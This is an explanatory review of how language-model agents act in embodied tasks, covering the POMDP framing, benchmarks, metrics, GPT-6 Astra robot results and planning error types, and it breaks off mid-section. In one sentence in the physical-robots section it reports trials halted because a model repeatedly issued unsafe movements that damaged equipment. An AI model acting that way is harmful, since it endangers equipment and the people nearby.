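# Why language-model agents choose poor actions in embodied tasks, and how interaction with the environment is meant to correct them

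## What does a language-model agent do in an embodied task, and what counts as a bad decision?

In an embodied task, an agent must perceive and change a physical or simulated world through a body or an avatar, such as by stacking blocks with a robot arm or fetching a mug in a simulated kitchen. Since about 2022, researchers have used large language models for much of the decision-making in these tasks. These models are neural networks that learn to predict text, and recent versions also take in images. They contain a good deal of household knowledge, but some of their mistakes look odd to a person. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that is asked how a kitchen robot should clean up a spilled drink. The model may suggest a vacuum cleaner even when the room has none or the robot couldn't use one.

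The usual way to correct an agent's poor actions is to have it interact with its environment. After each action, the agent receives feedback that it can use to choose the next action. To judge whether this works, we need to be clear about what the agent does at each step and what makes one choice worse than another.

### The loop, and how researchers write it down

*Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes ALFWorld, a widely used set of text-based household tasks where the loop is easiest to see. Each attempt starts with an instruction, such as putting a pillow in an armchair, and a short description of the room and its furniture. The agent responds with one action, such as going to the coffee table. The environment carries out the action or rejects it, then returns a new line of text. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal or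 runs out of steps.

An observation is what the agent reads or sees at one step, usually only part of the true state of the world. In the text worlds of *LangSuit·E* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024), for example, the agent learns only about objects that are within a set distance and not hidden by a wall. Environment feedback is a wider term for any signal the world returns after an action: a new observation, an error message, a sensor reading or a reward.

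The standard formal description is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has a set S of states (where every object is, which doors stand open), a set A of actions and a set O of observations. A transition function T gives the next state from the current state and the action, and a reward function R attaches a number to what happens. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to settle the next state, or at least its probabilities. "Partially observable" means that the agent never receives the state itself. Since a single observation leaves so much out, the agent has to choose on the strength of everything so far. In the notation of Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, lightly adapted:

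aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ, u), where hₜ = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

Here u is the instruction, hₜ is the history of actions and observations up to step t, and π is the policy, the probability distribution from which the agent draws its next action. A language model supplies that distribution through the probabilities it assigns to different continuations of the text. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one attempt.

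Lu et al. and Jia et al. both treat T as deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same outcome. This suits a text game, but a real robot arm given the same command may grip a cup once and knock it over the next time. T then has to give the probability of each outcome.

### The test worlds

Four kinds of test world recur in this research. *AI2-THOR* (Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2017) provides 120 near-photorealistic 3D rooms with objects that an agent can open, slice or switch on. In *VirtualHome* (Puig, Ra and colleagues, 2018), a character in a simulated home carries out activities written as programs. To watch television, for example, the character walks to the set, switches it on, walks to the sofa, sits down and watches. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) pairs text games with matching visual tasks in AI2-THOR's rooms, though much of the later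 work uses only the text games. The fourth kind consists of physical robot arms and simulations of them, such as RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tasks for a two-armed robot.

### Three ways for a model to act

The simplest arrangement gives the model a list of named skills, such as ALFWorld's commands "open", "heat" and "go to". SayCan, a system by Ahn and colleagues, used this arrangement on a real kitchen robot with 551 skills, such as finding a sponge. For each skill, the language model estimates how likely it is to be the right next step for the instruction. A second, separately trained function estimates how likely the robot is to complete that skill from its current state. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the highest product. The second number, which rules out the vacuum cleaner, measures an affordance, meaning what an object or situation allows a particular body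 to do.

Alternatively, the model can write control code. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) gave a model a few example instructions with matching programs and asked it to write new programs. When told to move a red block to the right, 5 cm at a time, while it was to the left of a blue bowl, the model wrote a loop that checked the block's position before each move, although its examples contained no such loop. Code can express arithmetic, conditions and repetition, which a fixed menu of actions lacks. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) argues that code is weak in physical tasks because it is discrete and symbolic, while physical movement is continuous and uncertain.

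The most direct option is for the model to issue movement commands. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo. At each turn, the model receives three camera views and the positions of both arms, and replies with a target position, orientation and gripper opening. Ordinary planning software then computes the joint movements needed to reach that target. Until recently, this level of control was left to vision-language-action models (VLAs), which learn from robot data to turn images and instructions directly into movements. GPT-6 Astra had no such training for the task.

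The best interface depends on the model and on what carries out the actions on the menu. Jia and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, a much older model, on the same tasks with fine-grained moves and with a higher-level "go to" command. When the tasks involved following short spatial instructions, the higher-level command raised the success rate from 13% to 77% and cut the average number of steps from 28.2 to 6.9. When the task was to tidy a room back to a target layout, the success rates were much closer (8% against 5%).

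Results with current models conflict on whether named skills improve performance. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, where it scored 34.6 out of 100 with named skills and 38.0 with plain movement targets. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, had one model write tools that each perform a complete motion, such as picking up an object and placing it, and let other models call them. Across five RoboDojo tasks and four models, success rose from 18.0% under direct control to 53.0% with the tools. One task inflates this gain because its tools contained part of the solution; without that task, success rose from 22.5% to 42.5%. The results most likely differ because Wang and colleagues' skills only repackaged the existing movement command, whereas Ge and colleagues' tools contained new control code.

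### Open loop and closed loop

An agent works in open loop when it carries out a fixed plan without using feedback, and in closed loop when it chooses each action based on the latest feedback. The interface alone does not determine which of these an agent does. Liang and colleagues' block-moving program checks the state of the world on every pass through its loop, although the model that wrote it takes no further part. ALFWorld is closed-loop at the level of commands, but in its visual version a single "go to" command expands into a series of small moves that the controller executes without feedback.

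Ge and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, in which two models used the same tools in two ways. In the first, the model inspected the scene and wrote a complete program in advance. In the second, it decided what to do next after every tool call. The programs succeeded in 12 of 50 episodes and the step-by-step decisions in 28. The programs could also branch on what each tool returned, so the difference comes from having the model itself look again. Fifty episodes over five tasks is a small sample, but in 17 of the matched pairs only the step-by-step agent succeeded, compared with one in which only the program did.

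Agents can observe their surroundings more or less often while they act. In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the arm finishes each planned motion before the model receives a new observation. Wang and colleagues cut every motion off after 20 control steps, about 0.8 seconds, and gave the model new images. The overall score rose from 34.7 to 38.0. Most of the gain came in tasks that demand precision, where the score rose from 9.4 to 25.0, and long tasks barely improved. Observing more often helps where small physical errors decide the outcome, but it requires more calls to the model.

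### Three kinds of bad choice

An action is infeasible if the environment rejects it because a precondition, something that must be true beforehand, is not met. In AI2-THOR, the command to open the microwave fails if the agent is not near the microwave. Zhang and colleagues' robot software likewise rejects an invalid target, so the arm stays still and the model gets an error. If the software accepts the target, the arm moves, and the model gets new images and how far the arm ended up from the target.

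An ineffective action succeeds but neither brings the agent closer to its goal nor yields useful information. Closing a drawer and reopening it is ineffective, but opening a drawer for the first time and finding it empty is useful because it rules out a location. In ALFWorld, infeasible and ineffective actions can be hard to tell apart because the environment replies "Nothing happens" both when a command fails and when it changes nothing.

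A suboptimal decision is a choice with a lower expected result than another action available at that moment. To make this exact, call the sum of rewards from now to the end of the attempt the return. Let Q(h, a) be the expected return if the agent, after history h, takes action a and then acts as well as anyone could with the same information. Let V(h) be the largest Q(h, a) over all available actions. The loss from a choice is then

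loss(h, a) = V(h) − Q(h, a),

the best achievable expected return minus the expected return after that choice. It is zero for the best action and positive for every worse one. Ahn and colleagues use a related Q that assumes the agent goes on with its own policy afterwards, flaws included. The two can disagree: a delicate grasp may be the best move for an expert and a poor one for an agent that tends to drop things.

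Infeasible and ineffective actions are usually also suboptimal, since they use up a step. But pulling at a drawer may be the quickest way to find out that it is locked.

Whether a detour counts as a bad decision depends on the reward. If reaching the goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0, with no discount for delay, the expected return is the probability of success. A detour then does no harm unless it makes the agent run out of steps. To count waste as a fault, the reward must penalize time, for example by giving −1 per step.

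### An invented example: the bowl

Suppose an agent must fetch a bowl. The bowl is in the cupboard with probability 0.6, on the table with probability 0.3 and in the sink with probability 0.1. Each stop costs the same, and the agent always recognises the bowl when it gets there. Searching in that order takes on average

0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 stops.

The reverse order takes

0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.5 stops.

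Both agents always find the bowl, but with a reward of −1 per stop, the reverse order loses one stop on average. The definition above divides this loss between the agent's first two choices. If the agent starts at the sink but then tries the cupboard before the table, it needs 2.2 stops on average, which is 0.7 more than the best order, so the first choice has a loss of 0.7. In nine cases out of ten the sink is empty, and the bowl is then twice as likely to be in the cupboard as on the table. Going to the table next therefore has a loss of a third of a stop in those cases, which adds the remaining 0.3 to the average.

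If the bowl happens to be in the sink, the sensible agent makes three stops and the other makes one. The sensible agent still decided well, because the loss compares expectations given what the agent knew, and it had no reason to expect the bowl there. An observer will be misled in this way on one attempt in ten. Real evaluations have the same noise. Wang and colleagues found RoboDojo tasks on which a single near-miss moved the score by 50 points or more, and ran 23 of the 42 tasks on four layouts each to make the comparison more reliable.

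### What the usual measures catch

The most common measure is the success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the goal, regardless of how many steps they take. Both agents in the bowl example have a success rate of 100%.

For navigation, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed success weighted by path length (SPL), which remains a standard measure:

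SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of attempts, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the route the agent took. An agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary scores 0.5, and so does one that takes the shortest route but fails half the time, which is a reason to report the success rate as well. Even an ideal search scores below 1, because the shortest route assumes the agent knows where the goal is. If distance is counted in stops instead of metres, the sensible bowl-seeker scores about 0.78 and the other 0.45. SPL also doesn't count waste that adds no distance, such as pausing or turning in place, as *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out.

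Anderson and colleagues also insisted that the agent declare when it has finished, so that passing the goal by accident does not count as success. The oracle success rate drops this requirement and counts any attempt in which the agent came close enough to the goal at any point. According to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), a large gap between the success rate and the oracle success rate indicates that the agent has trouble knowing when to stop.

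For household tasks, the progress rate gives partial credit by recording the largest share of subgoals the agent had met at any one point. Lu and colleagues added redundancy steps, the number of steps after the last new subgoal was met. They set this number to zero for every successful attempt, so it counts only steps without progress before a failure and misses the extra steps in the slower bowl search. Average step counts include those extra steps, but they need to be read alongside the success rate, because an agent that gives up at once has a very low average.

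Robot studies increasingly report the number of model calls or the cost per attempt too. Wang and colleagues also had a separate model review videos of 42 attempts in each set-up. GPT-6 Astra adjusted its cameras 211 times with named skills and 59 times with plain movement targets, but its score did not improve with named skills.

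## How well do current models act in simulated and physical environments?

By late 2026, the strongest language models can control a simulated robot well enough to finish many household tasks, but none can finish certain chores that look just as simple. The newest broad comparison is AA-Robotics-Sim, which the testing company Artificial Analysis released on 25 November 2026, a month after a first test on physical robot arms. In this comparison, described in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controls a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model runs as a coding agent, so it can write and execute programs.

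For each of ten tasks, the model gets five practice episodes, each in a new scene. It keeps only the files it wrote during practice, such as notes and code. It then attempts the task in ten more scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details, starting each from a fresh copy of those files. A full success earns 100 points, and partial progress earns fewer.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. Astra fully succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Fable and 41 for Sol. Astra's 39 failed episodes earned about 26 points each on average, so few of its points came from near-misses.

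GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect on three tasks: playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brings. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package. The dishwasher task requires much less thought, since the robot only has to move one dish from a table to the rack, but the models together got the dish there in only five of 90 episodes. In the laundry task, no model ended an episode with any item in the washing machine. The likely difficulty is keeping hold of a dish or a limp piece of cloth while reaching into a machine. Precision alone can't explain the failures, because the piano and conveyor tasks also require it.

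### How four studies connected GPT-6 Astra to a robot

The most detailed evidence is about GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model that OpenAI released in September 2026. Four studies from September and October tested it as a robot controller, and their scores are hard to interpret without knowing what the model was given in each study.

Zhang and colleagues used the interface described in the previous section, in which the model specifies target poses for the arms. They also supplied a short description of the task and its scoring and allowed 100 model calls per episode.

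Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, had the model issue relative moves of up to 20 cm and a quarter turn. It could also look up earlier observations and query the simulator to check whether the task was complete. The completion check is a real advantage, because a robot in a physical kitchen has no simulator to query.

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot team, 2026), from a robotics company, covers six domains, from controlling grippers to walking. It compares direct control, where GPT-6 Astra generates every command, with hybrid control, where it works with a trained policy. In most of the hybrid manipulation tests, a vision-language-action (VLA) model called π0.5 proposes a short sequence of movements, and GPT-6 Astra either accepts it or replaces it with a correction.

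The fourth study, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), is by a joint team led by the Chinese company SenseTime. Before testing, the model analyzed recordings of successful attempts from each benchmark's training data, where available. It turned them into a package of notes, reference movements and code, which the team then froze.

The simulations pause during each model call. In the Galbot team's longest walking run, 30 seconds of simulated motion took 250 model calls averaging about 40 seconds each, or roughly two and three-quarter hours in total. A trained motion planner needed about 0.08 seconds per call on the same course.

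### Comparison with policies trained on robot data

On RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of Zhang and colleagues' 2,100 trials. All 40 publicly listed policies trained on robot data, including the leading VLAs, scored lower, and the best of them, DM0.5, reached 19.3%. Through the same interface as GPT-6 Astra, the older GPT-5.5 scored 0.9% and DeepSeek-Flash 1.9%, so the result is weak evidence about language models in general. The comparison with the trained policies is also slightly uneven, because they did not receive the text about the task that the language models did.

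GPT-6 Astra did better than the trained policy DM0.5 on RoboDojo's open-ended tasks, where it reached 31.0% against 2.1%, but worse on precision tasks, with 4.0% against 16.8%. The differences are larger on individual tasks. GPT-6 Astra arranged objects into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no trained policy passed 5%. It never succeeded at inserting tubes, which DM0.5 did in 59% of attempts. In a mahjong task, Zhang and colleagues show GPT-6 Astra choosing the correct tile, yet it completed none of its 50 attempts, while the best trained policy completed 90%.

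Zhou and colleagues found a similar split across five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it involves | GPT-6 Astra | A leading trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | Household objects in altered scenes | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | Two arms, varied scenes | 76.0% | 66.8% |
| UniVTAC | Touch sensing and insertion | 72.5% | 62.9% |
| RoboDojo | Two arms, 42 mixed tasks | 26.9% | 19.3% |
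| RoboCasa GR1 | Humanoid with dexterous hands | 19.0% | 60.5% |

Zhou and colleagues report that the model had demonstrations in its context, although they call these results zero-shot, meaning without examples. The model had not been trained on robot data for these benchmarks. Such training seems to matter most when the robot has hands with many joints instead of simple grippers.

A hybrid of the two kinds of system can outperform either alone. On ten RoboDojo tasks, the Galbot team recorded 24 successes in 50 attempts (48%) for the hybrid and 13 (26%) for direct control. Published results for π0.5, reweighted to the same tasks, give a success rate of about 16%. The VLA supplied 86% of the hybrid's movement steps, so a fairly small number of corrections made a large difference.

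How much the hybrid helps depends on how well the VLA's training fits the task. A VLA that keeps proposing unsuitable movements takes up attention and provides little help. On RoboLab, a set of mostly simple pick-and-place tasks that π0.5 had not trained on, direct control succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, the hybrid in 46 and π0.5 in 18. On mobile household tasks that combined steps in ways outside the VLA's training, direct control completed 14 of 25 episodes, the hybrid nine and the VLA one.

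The language model also has to check the VLA's proposed movements. When the SenseTime-led team had GPT-6 Astra set subgoals and π0.5 carry them out without review, success on RoboDojo was 5.8%, no better than the 6.9% of π0.5 alone. Success rose to 23.6% when GPT-6 Astra reviewed each movement before the robot made it. Reviewing four movements at a time gave 25.8% and used about a third as many tokens (the units of text used to measure model usage).

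### What the models do well

The clearest strength of current models is understanding the task. Zhou and colleagues grouped their 164 tasks by what each demands, with some tasks in several groups. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 73% of episodes on tasks that depend on interpreting an instruction or a rule, but in only 33% to 36% on those that need a long sequence of steps, tight tolerances or combined rotation and movement.

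Part of this gap comes from the mix of benchmarks. LIBERO-Plus, where the model did best overall, supplies 350 of the 580 episodes in the understanding group. Within RoboDojo alone, the gap narrows to 31% for understanding against 16% for precision. On RoboTwin 2.0, the model succeeded 77.5% of the time on tasks with tight tolerances, slightly more often than on the benchmark as a whole. Precision is therefore a serious weakness on only some benchmarks.

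Navigation is also strong, at least in simulation. The Galbot team gave the model one forward-facing camera and no map, and let it move in 25 cm steps and 30° turns. It reached the goal in 46 of 50 episodes on RxR, a test of following detailed route instructions, while the best specialised navigation model they ran reached it in 36. On HM3D, which gives the model only the name of an object to find, it succeeded in 41 of 50 episodes, against 33 for the best specialised model. However, its routes were far from direct. SPL, which discounts success by extra distance, was 77% on RxR and only 44% on HM3D.

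GPT-6 Astra can sometimes recover from errors in its movements. Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight pick-up scenes that the model had already solved. When they shifted every movement by a random amount averaging 10 cm, it still succeeded in three. When they reversed the coordinate axes, it succeeded in four, and in one of those runs it wrote that it had mixed up forward and back. Eight scenes are too few for firm rates, and the model may have succeeded in some by retrying until a grasp happened to work. But the traces do show it changing its commands after seeing where the arm went.

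### Where physical control breaks down

Physical contact with objects is the most persistent problem. The Galbot team asked GPT-6 Astra to keep turning an object already held in a robot hand, and compared it with policies trained specifically for this task by reinforcement learning, which improves behaviour through trial and reward. With a rectangular block, the trained policy was on target in 63.5% of time steps and GPT-6 Astra in 4.4%. Neither dropped the block, but GPT-6 Astra turned it too slowly, because turning an object in the hand means letting go with some fingers while others keep supporting it.

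Models have similar trouble with movements that must combine position and rotation. Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark, LIBERO-GeoMotion, with simple instructions but difficult geometry. One task is to carry a long bar through a narrow opening, which requires turning the bar while moving it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in four of 36 scenes without demonstrations and in half of them with demonstrations. In another task, it knocked over a vase while carrying a mango past it, apparently because it had planned for the mango's destination but not for the space the mango would pass through on the way.

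GPT-6 Astra controls walking much better when it chooses only a speed and direction, and an existing controller moves the legs, than when it has to write out the whole body's motion. The Galbot team had it write the full motion in half-second pieces, each with 1,625 numbers that had to be consistent with one another. It failed to reach the goal in all five attempts on one obstacle course. In its best attempt, it stayed upright for 30 seconds and got 2.6 m closer to the goal, while a trained motion planner finished the course in 13 seconds. With the existing controller moving the legs, it beat the best of three published learning methods on 13 of 30 tasks in HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks, but it met the benchmark's own standard for success on only six.

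### How simulation scores come close to 100%

In the SenseTime-led team's baseline on RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra chose one arm movement at a time without demonstrations and had a success rate of 15.6%. The team raised this to 81.9% by giving the model a package of material from demonstrations and allowing up to ten times the usual number of steps.

Under these conditions the model exceeded 95% on SIMPLE, a humanoid benchmark, and on the LIBERO family of tests, and reached 87.3% on DexJoCo, which uses dexterous hands. The extra steps helped most on RoboDojo, where success roughly tripled. About three quarters of the episodes unfinished at the normal limit eventually succeeded, so a standard step limit evidently cuts off many attempts the model could still complete.

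Two features of the set-up make the model look more capable than it is. A failed attempt only uses up steps, unless it does damage that the model can't undo. The simulator also ends the episode as soon as the goal is met, so the model doesn't have to recognise success, which it often fails to do. In one RoboDojo task, it wrongly judged that a mug was hung because the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image. In another, after storing a laptop and hanging up a pair of headphones, it went back to adjust an earcup and pulled the headphones off their stand. Extra steps helped little on LHPR-VLN, a benchmark of long, multi-stage navigation tasks, where the success rate remained the lowest of the 12 benchmarks.

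Demonstrations account for part of the rise, but studies have found opposite effects. In the SenseTime-led tests, demonstrations raised success on four SIMPLE tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%. In 340 matched attempts on RoboDojo, Zhang and colleagues found that a single demonstration with images and arm positions lowered success from 22.9% to 17.9%, and a text version lowered it to 12.9%. The demonstration came from a different layout of the same task, so the model may have copied positions that no longer applied. The SenseTime-led package draws on a whole training set and includes code for adapting movements to the current scene. These differences may explain the conflicting results, but no experiment has isolated their effect. The package helped less the more the test tasks differed from the demonstrations.

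The high scores are slow and expensive to obtain. On LIBERO-Long++, which the model almost always solves, an episode took nearly an hour and about a million tokens, which the team prices at roughly one dollar. On RoboDojo, the standard limit allows 8 to 76 seconds of robot motion, but the model spent an average of 55 minutes computing. With the extended limit, an episode took more than three hours. Zhou and colleagues measured 28 minutes per RoboDojo episode in their own set-up, which is still more than ten times as long as a family of VLAs needed.

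### Physical robots

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also reports trials on eight physical robots, including single arms, wheeled robots and a humanoid. In these trials, the model had written information from a person but no demonstrations, and usually had 60 minutes per trial. It moved rigid objects successfully in 17 of 18 trials, about as reliably as in simulation. It folded cloth in two of four trials on one arm. It failed in all 11 attempts to insert a plug, across three robots.

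On one wheeled robot, it completed 9 of 23 navigation and search trials, well below the simulated navigation scores above, though the tasks differ. A simulated robot that moves in exact 25 cm steps, in an environment that pauses between actions, avoids many of the difficulties of driving a real one.

More attempts do not lead to success on hardware as they do in simulation. When the gripper touched the table during cloth folding, a protective stop usually ended the trial. An overheating torso ended both attempts at collecting flowers. On the humanoid, thinking took up about 90% of each run, and a single manipulation trial lasted more than an hour. Human help made a large difference in some cases. With one pair of robot hands, the model failed all three grasping trials, then succeeded in all three after a person wrote grasping routines for it.

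The trials did produce some impressive behaviour. A one-armed robot trying to put a flower in a vase had no close view of the vase's mouth, and it failed. With a two-armed robot, GPT-6 Astra moved the free arm until its wrist camera showed the opening, then inserted the flower. Zhang and colleagues saw the same behaviour in simulation, but their instructions had advised the model to use an idle camera.

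In physical trials by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in ten of 25 attempts without a demonstration and in 20 of 25 after one demonstration of a similar task. It completed simple pick-and-place tasks every time in both conditions. When it had to grasp a mango too long for the gripper, with a peach in the way, it failed all five attempts without a demonstration and succeeded in three of five with one. Zhang and colleagues stopped their physical trials early because the model repeatedly issued unsafe movements, some of which damaged the equipment, though nobody was hurt.

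Models can be much faster than people when the work is mainly programming. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 set up a robot dog without human help, completing four tasks, such as connecting to the camera, in under ten minutes. The year before, the faster of two teams of robotics non-experts had needed 181 minutes, with help from an earlier Claude model. The robot still could not fetch a beach ball, because Claude's program could position it behind the ball but could not push the ball back under control.

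Delay can also make a correct decision fail, as the SenseTime-led team showed in a simulated apartment where time keeps running while the model thinks. GPT-6 Astra watched an egg cook and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. But each decision took several seconds, and the burner stayed on for about 90 seconds after the egg had set, by which time it had charred.

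## Which mistakes make an action impossible or a plan miss its goal?

A robot's plan can fail before the robot moves if the agent has misread the instruction, left out a step or relied on an object that isn't in the room. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such mistakes by splitting household planning into four stages and testing 18 language models on each. The models are now old, but researchers still use the benchmark and its names for the errors.

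### Four stages, tested one at a time

The Embodied Agent Interface (EAI) leaves out perception and motor control. The model reads a text description of the objects in the scene, their states (open, switched on) and their relations (a rag on a window).

In goal interpretation, the model turns an instruction into formal conditions for success. In subgoal decomposition, it lists the intermediate states that lead to those conditions. For cleaning a fridge, the cloth must first be soaked, then the agent must be holding it next to the fridge, and finally the fridge must be clean. In action sequencing, the model writes the actions. In transition modelling, it states what must be true before each action and what the action changes. Li and colleagues supplied correct inputs for every stage, so a misread goal could not lower the score for action sequencing.

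They wrote goals in a simple form of temporal logic:

g = a₁ then … then aₖ then (p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₗ)

The a's are actions that must happen in that order, and the p's are facts that must hold at the end. The actions are needed because some tasks don't change the final state. For example, petting a cat requires touching it but leaves it in the same state. Several answers can be correct, because if each jar needs an apple, it doesn't matter which apple goes in which jar.

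The tasks come from two simulators of household activities. The 338 VirtualHome instructions take 8.8 steps on average, and the 100 BEHAVIOR tasks take 14.6.

### Misreading the goal

EAI scores a goal by comparing the model's conditions with a reference list. Precision is the share of the model's conditions that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the model found. The F1 score combines them:

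F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP counts correct conditions, FP counts wrong additions, and FN counts omissions. *Generate-then-Rank* (Lei and Liang, 2026) uses the example of washing dishes with a dishwasher. The reference has five conditions: the dishwasher is closed and switched on, and a plate, a cup and dish soap are in it. A model that omits the soap scores 8/9, or 0.89. A model that finds all five but adds two intermediate conditions, such as holding the plate, scores 10/12, or 0.83.

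Models often mistake an intermediate state for part of the goal. For a VirtualHome task called "Drink", GPT-4o listed an open freezer among the final conditions, so a planner given those conditions would have to leave the freezer open. Across VirtualHome, GPT-4o found 59% of the required conditions, but only 26% of the conditions it listed were correct. Its F1 score was 36.5%, compared with 79.2% on BEHAVIOR, whose instructions are much closer to the formal goals.

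Models also leave out facts that people rarely mention. Asked to serve a meal, every model put the chicken on the table instead of on a plate, probably because people talk about putting the chicken on the table.

Some of these errors come more from not knowing the benchmark's conventions than from misunderstanding the household. Lei and Liang trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 274 examples, and its score on 68 VirtualHome instructions rose from 0.26 to 0.72. The examples all came from other kinds of task, so the model most likely learned which conditions the reference lists tend to include. Low VirtualHome scores therefore exaggerate how badly models understand instructions.

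Relations between objects remained difficult after this training, with an F1 of 0.61 compared with 0.88 for the states of single objects. Part of the problem was that the model did not always choose the best answer it had generated. Lei and Liang had a further-trained version generate up to nine different goals per instruction and pick the one to which it assigned the highest probability. It picked an imperfect set of relations for 30 of the 68 instructions, although in 19 of those cases it had also generated a better set.

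### Plans that the environment rejects

A correct goal can still lead to a plan that the simulator won't carry out. Li and colleagues distinguish these errors:

- A missing step leaves a precondition unmet. The agent reaches for something in a closed box, or tries to walk while it is still sitting down.
- A wrong order puts the necessary actions in a sequence that doesn't work.
- An affordance error applies an action to an unsuitable object, such as trying to open a plate.
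- A hallucination names an object or action that doesn't exist in the simulator.
- An additional step tries to bring about something that is already true, such as opening an open box.

EAI has no separate category for losing track of the state. An agent that forgets what its own actions changed can make a missing-step, wrong-order or additional-step error, depending on what it forgot.

Missing steps were the largest problem. On BEHAVIOR, 53% of GPT-4o's plans ran to the end and 47% reached the goal. Its plans had missing steps in 36% of cases and steps in the wrong order in 9%, while affordance errors and hallucinations affected only 1% each. With OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, 91% of plans ran to the end, 81% reached the goal, and only 6% had missing steps.

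Reasoning training did not help everywhere. In VirtualHome, 65% of o1-preview's plans reached the goal, against 78% for Mistral Large, a model without that training. About 12% of o1-preview's plans there contained hallucinations, and another 7% were in a format the simulator could not read.

Some models did better planning in subgoals and others did better planning in actions, and the results also varied by benchmark. For subgoal plans, Li and colleagues used a search program to find the actions connecting each subgoal to the next, and limited how many it could insert. On BEHAVIOR, o1-preview succeeded on 60% of tasks this way, compared with 81% when it wrote the actions itself. GPT-4o did about equally well both ways. In VirtualHome, most models did better with subgoals.

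Additional steps were common in the VirtualHome subgoal plans, but many did no harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet included them in 25% of its plans, yet 92% of all its plans ran to the end. Such steps mostly waste time, which the next section covers.

### Wrong rules about what actions do

In the transition-modelling test, the models wrote rules for each action in PDDL, a language used by planning software. A rule for brushing teeth, for example, should require the agent to be holding a toothbrush. The models handled such requirements poorly. In VirtualHome, o1-preview's rules had an F1 of 12% on relations such as holding, compared with 59% on the states of objects.

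Bad rules can make planning look easier than it is. Gemini 1.5 Pro's VirtualHome rules had an overall F1 of 34%, but planning software found a plan with them in 92% of cases. If a rule omits the requirement that a door be open, the software finds a plan sooner because it doesn't have to include opening the door, but the plan then fails in the real environment. Li and colleagues found that models tended to omit object states from preconditions and list too many of them as effects.

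### An invented plan with four mistakes

Suppose a one-armed robot must serve a mug of hot water at the table. The mug is in a closed cupboard, and a kettle full of cold water stands on the stove. The kettle is the old-fashioned sort that the stove heats. The robot writes this plan:

| Step | Mistake | Message the environment could return |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take the mug from the cupboard | Missing precondition: the cupboard is closed | "Cannot take mug: cupboard is closed." |
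| 2. Put the mug on the counter | None | "Success." |
| 3. Switch on the kettle | Misused object: this kettle has no switch | "Kettle cannot be switched on." |
| 4. Take the kettle and pour water into the mug | None | "Success." |
| 5. Take the mug | Lost track of state: the hand still holds the kettle | "Cannot take mug: hand is not free." |
| 6. Put the mug on the tray and carry it to the table | Non-existent object: there is no tray | "No object called 'tray' found." |

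A simulator would normally stop at step 1, so each later message applies only if the earlier mistakes have been fixed. The messages for steps 1 and 5 both report an unmet precondition, but the causes differ. The robot never opened the cupboard it needed in step 1, while step 5 fails because the robot filled its hand in step 4 and then planned as if the hand were empty.

Deleting a rejected step does not always fix the plan. If the robot responds to the third message by deleting step 3, the remaining plan can run without error and deliver cold water. The robot should turn on the stove instead. A later section discusses failures that produce no error message.

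Real test environments often give the agent less information than the table does. EmbodiedBench, a benchmark for agents that see through a camera, does give reasons for failure, according to *EmbodiExp* (2026). The tests in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) report success or a short reason for failure, but one such reason is only that the action "could not be grounded from this pose", meaning that the simulator could not match the command to a suitable object from where the agent stood. The object could be missing, or the agent could be in a bad position. VIGIL, a benchmark from *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), sends new camera images but does not report whether the action worked, so a robot would have to notice for itself that its hand had closed on nothing.

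### When the task doesn't fit the room

Hallucinations were rare in many of the EAI results, but those tasks were possible in the scenes provided. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models when the task did not match the scene, using 2,574 test cases made by altering EAI's goal-interpretation prompts in four ways.

The first change added an object to the instruction that was irrelevant to the task and absent from the scene. The second removed a required object from the scene. The third replaced object names with synonyms, such as "pail" for "bucket". The fourth replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one, so a model might have to wash clothes in a room containing only a table and a plate.

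The table gives the percentage of objects in each model's VirtualHome answers that were not in the scene:

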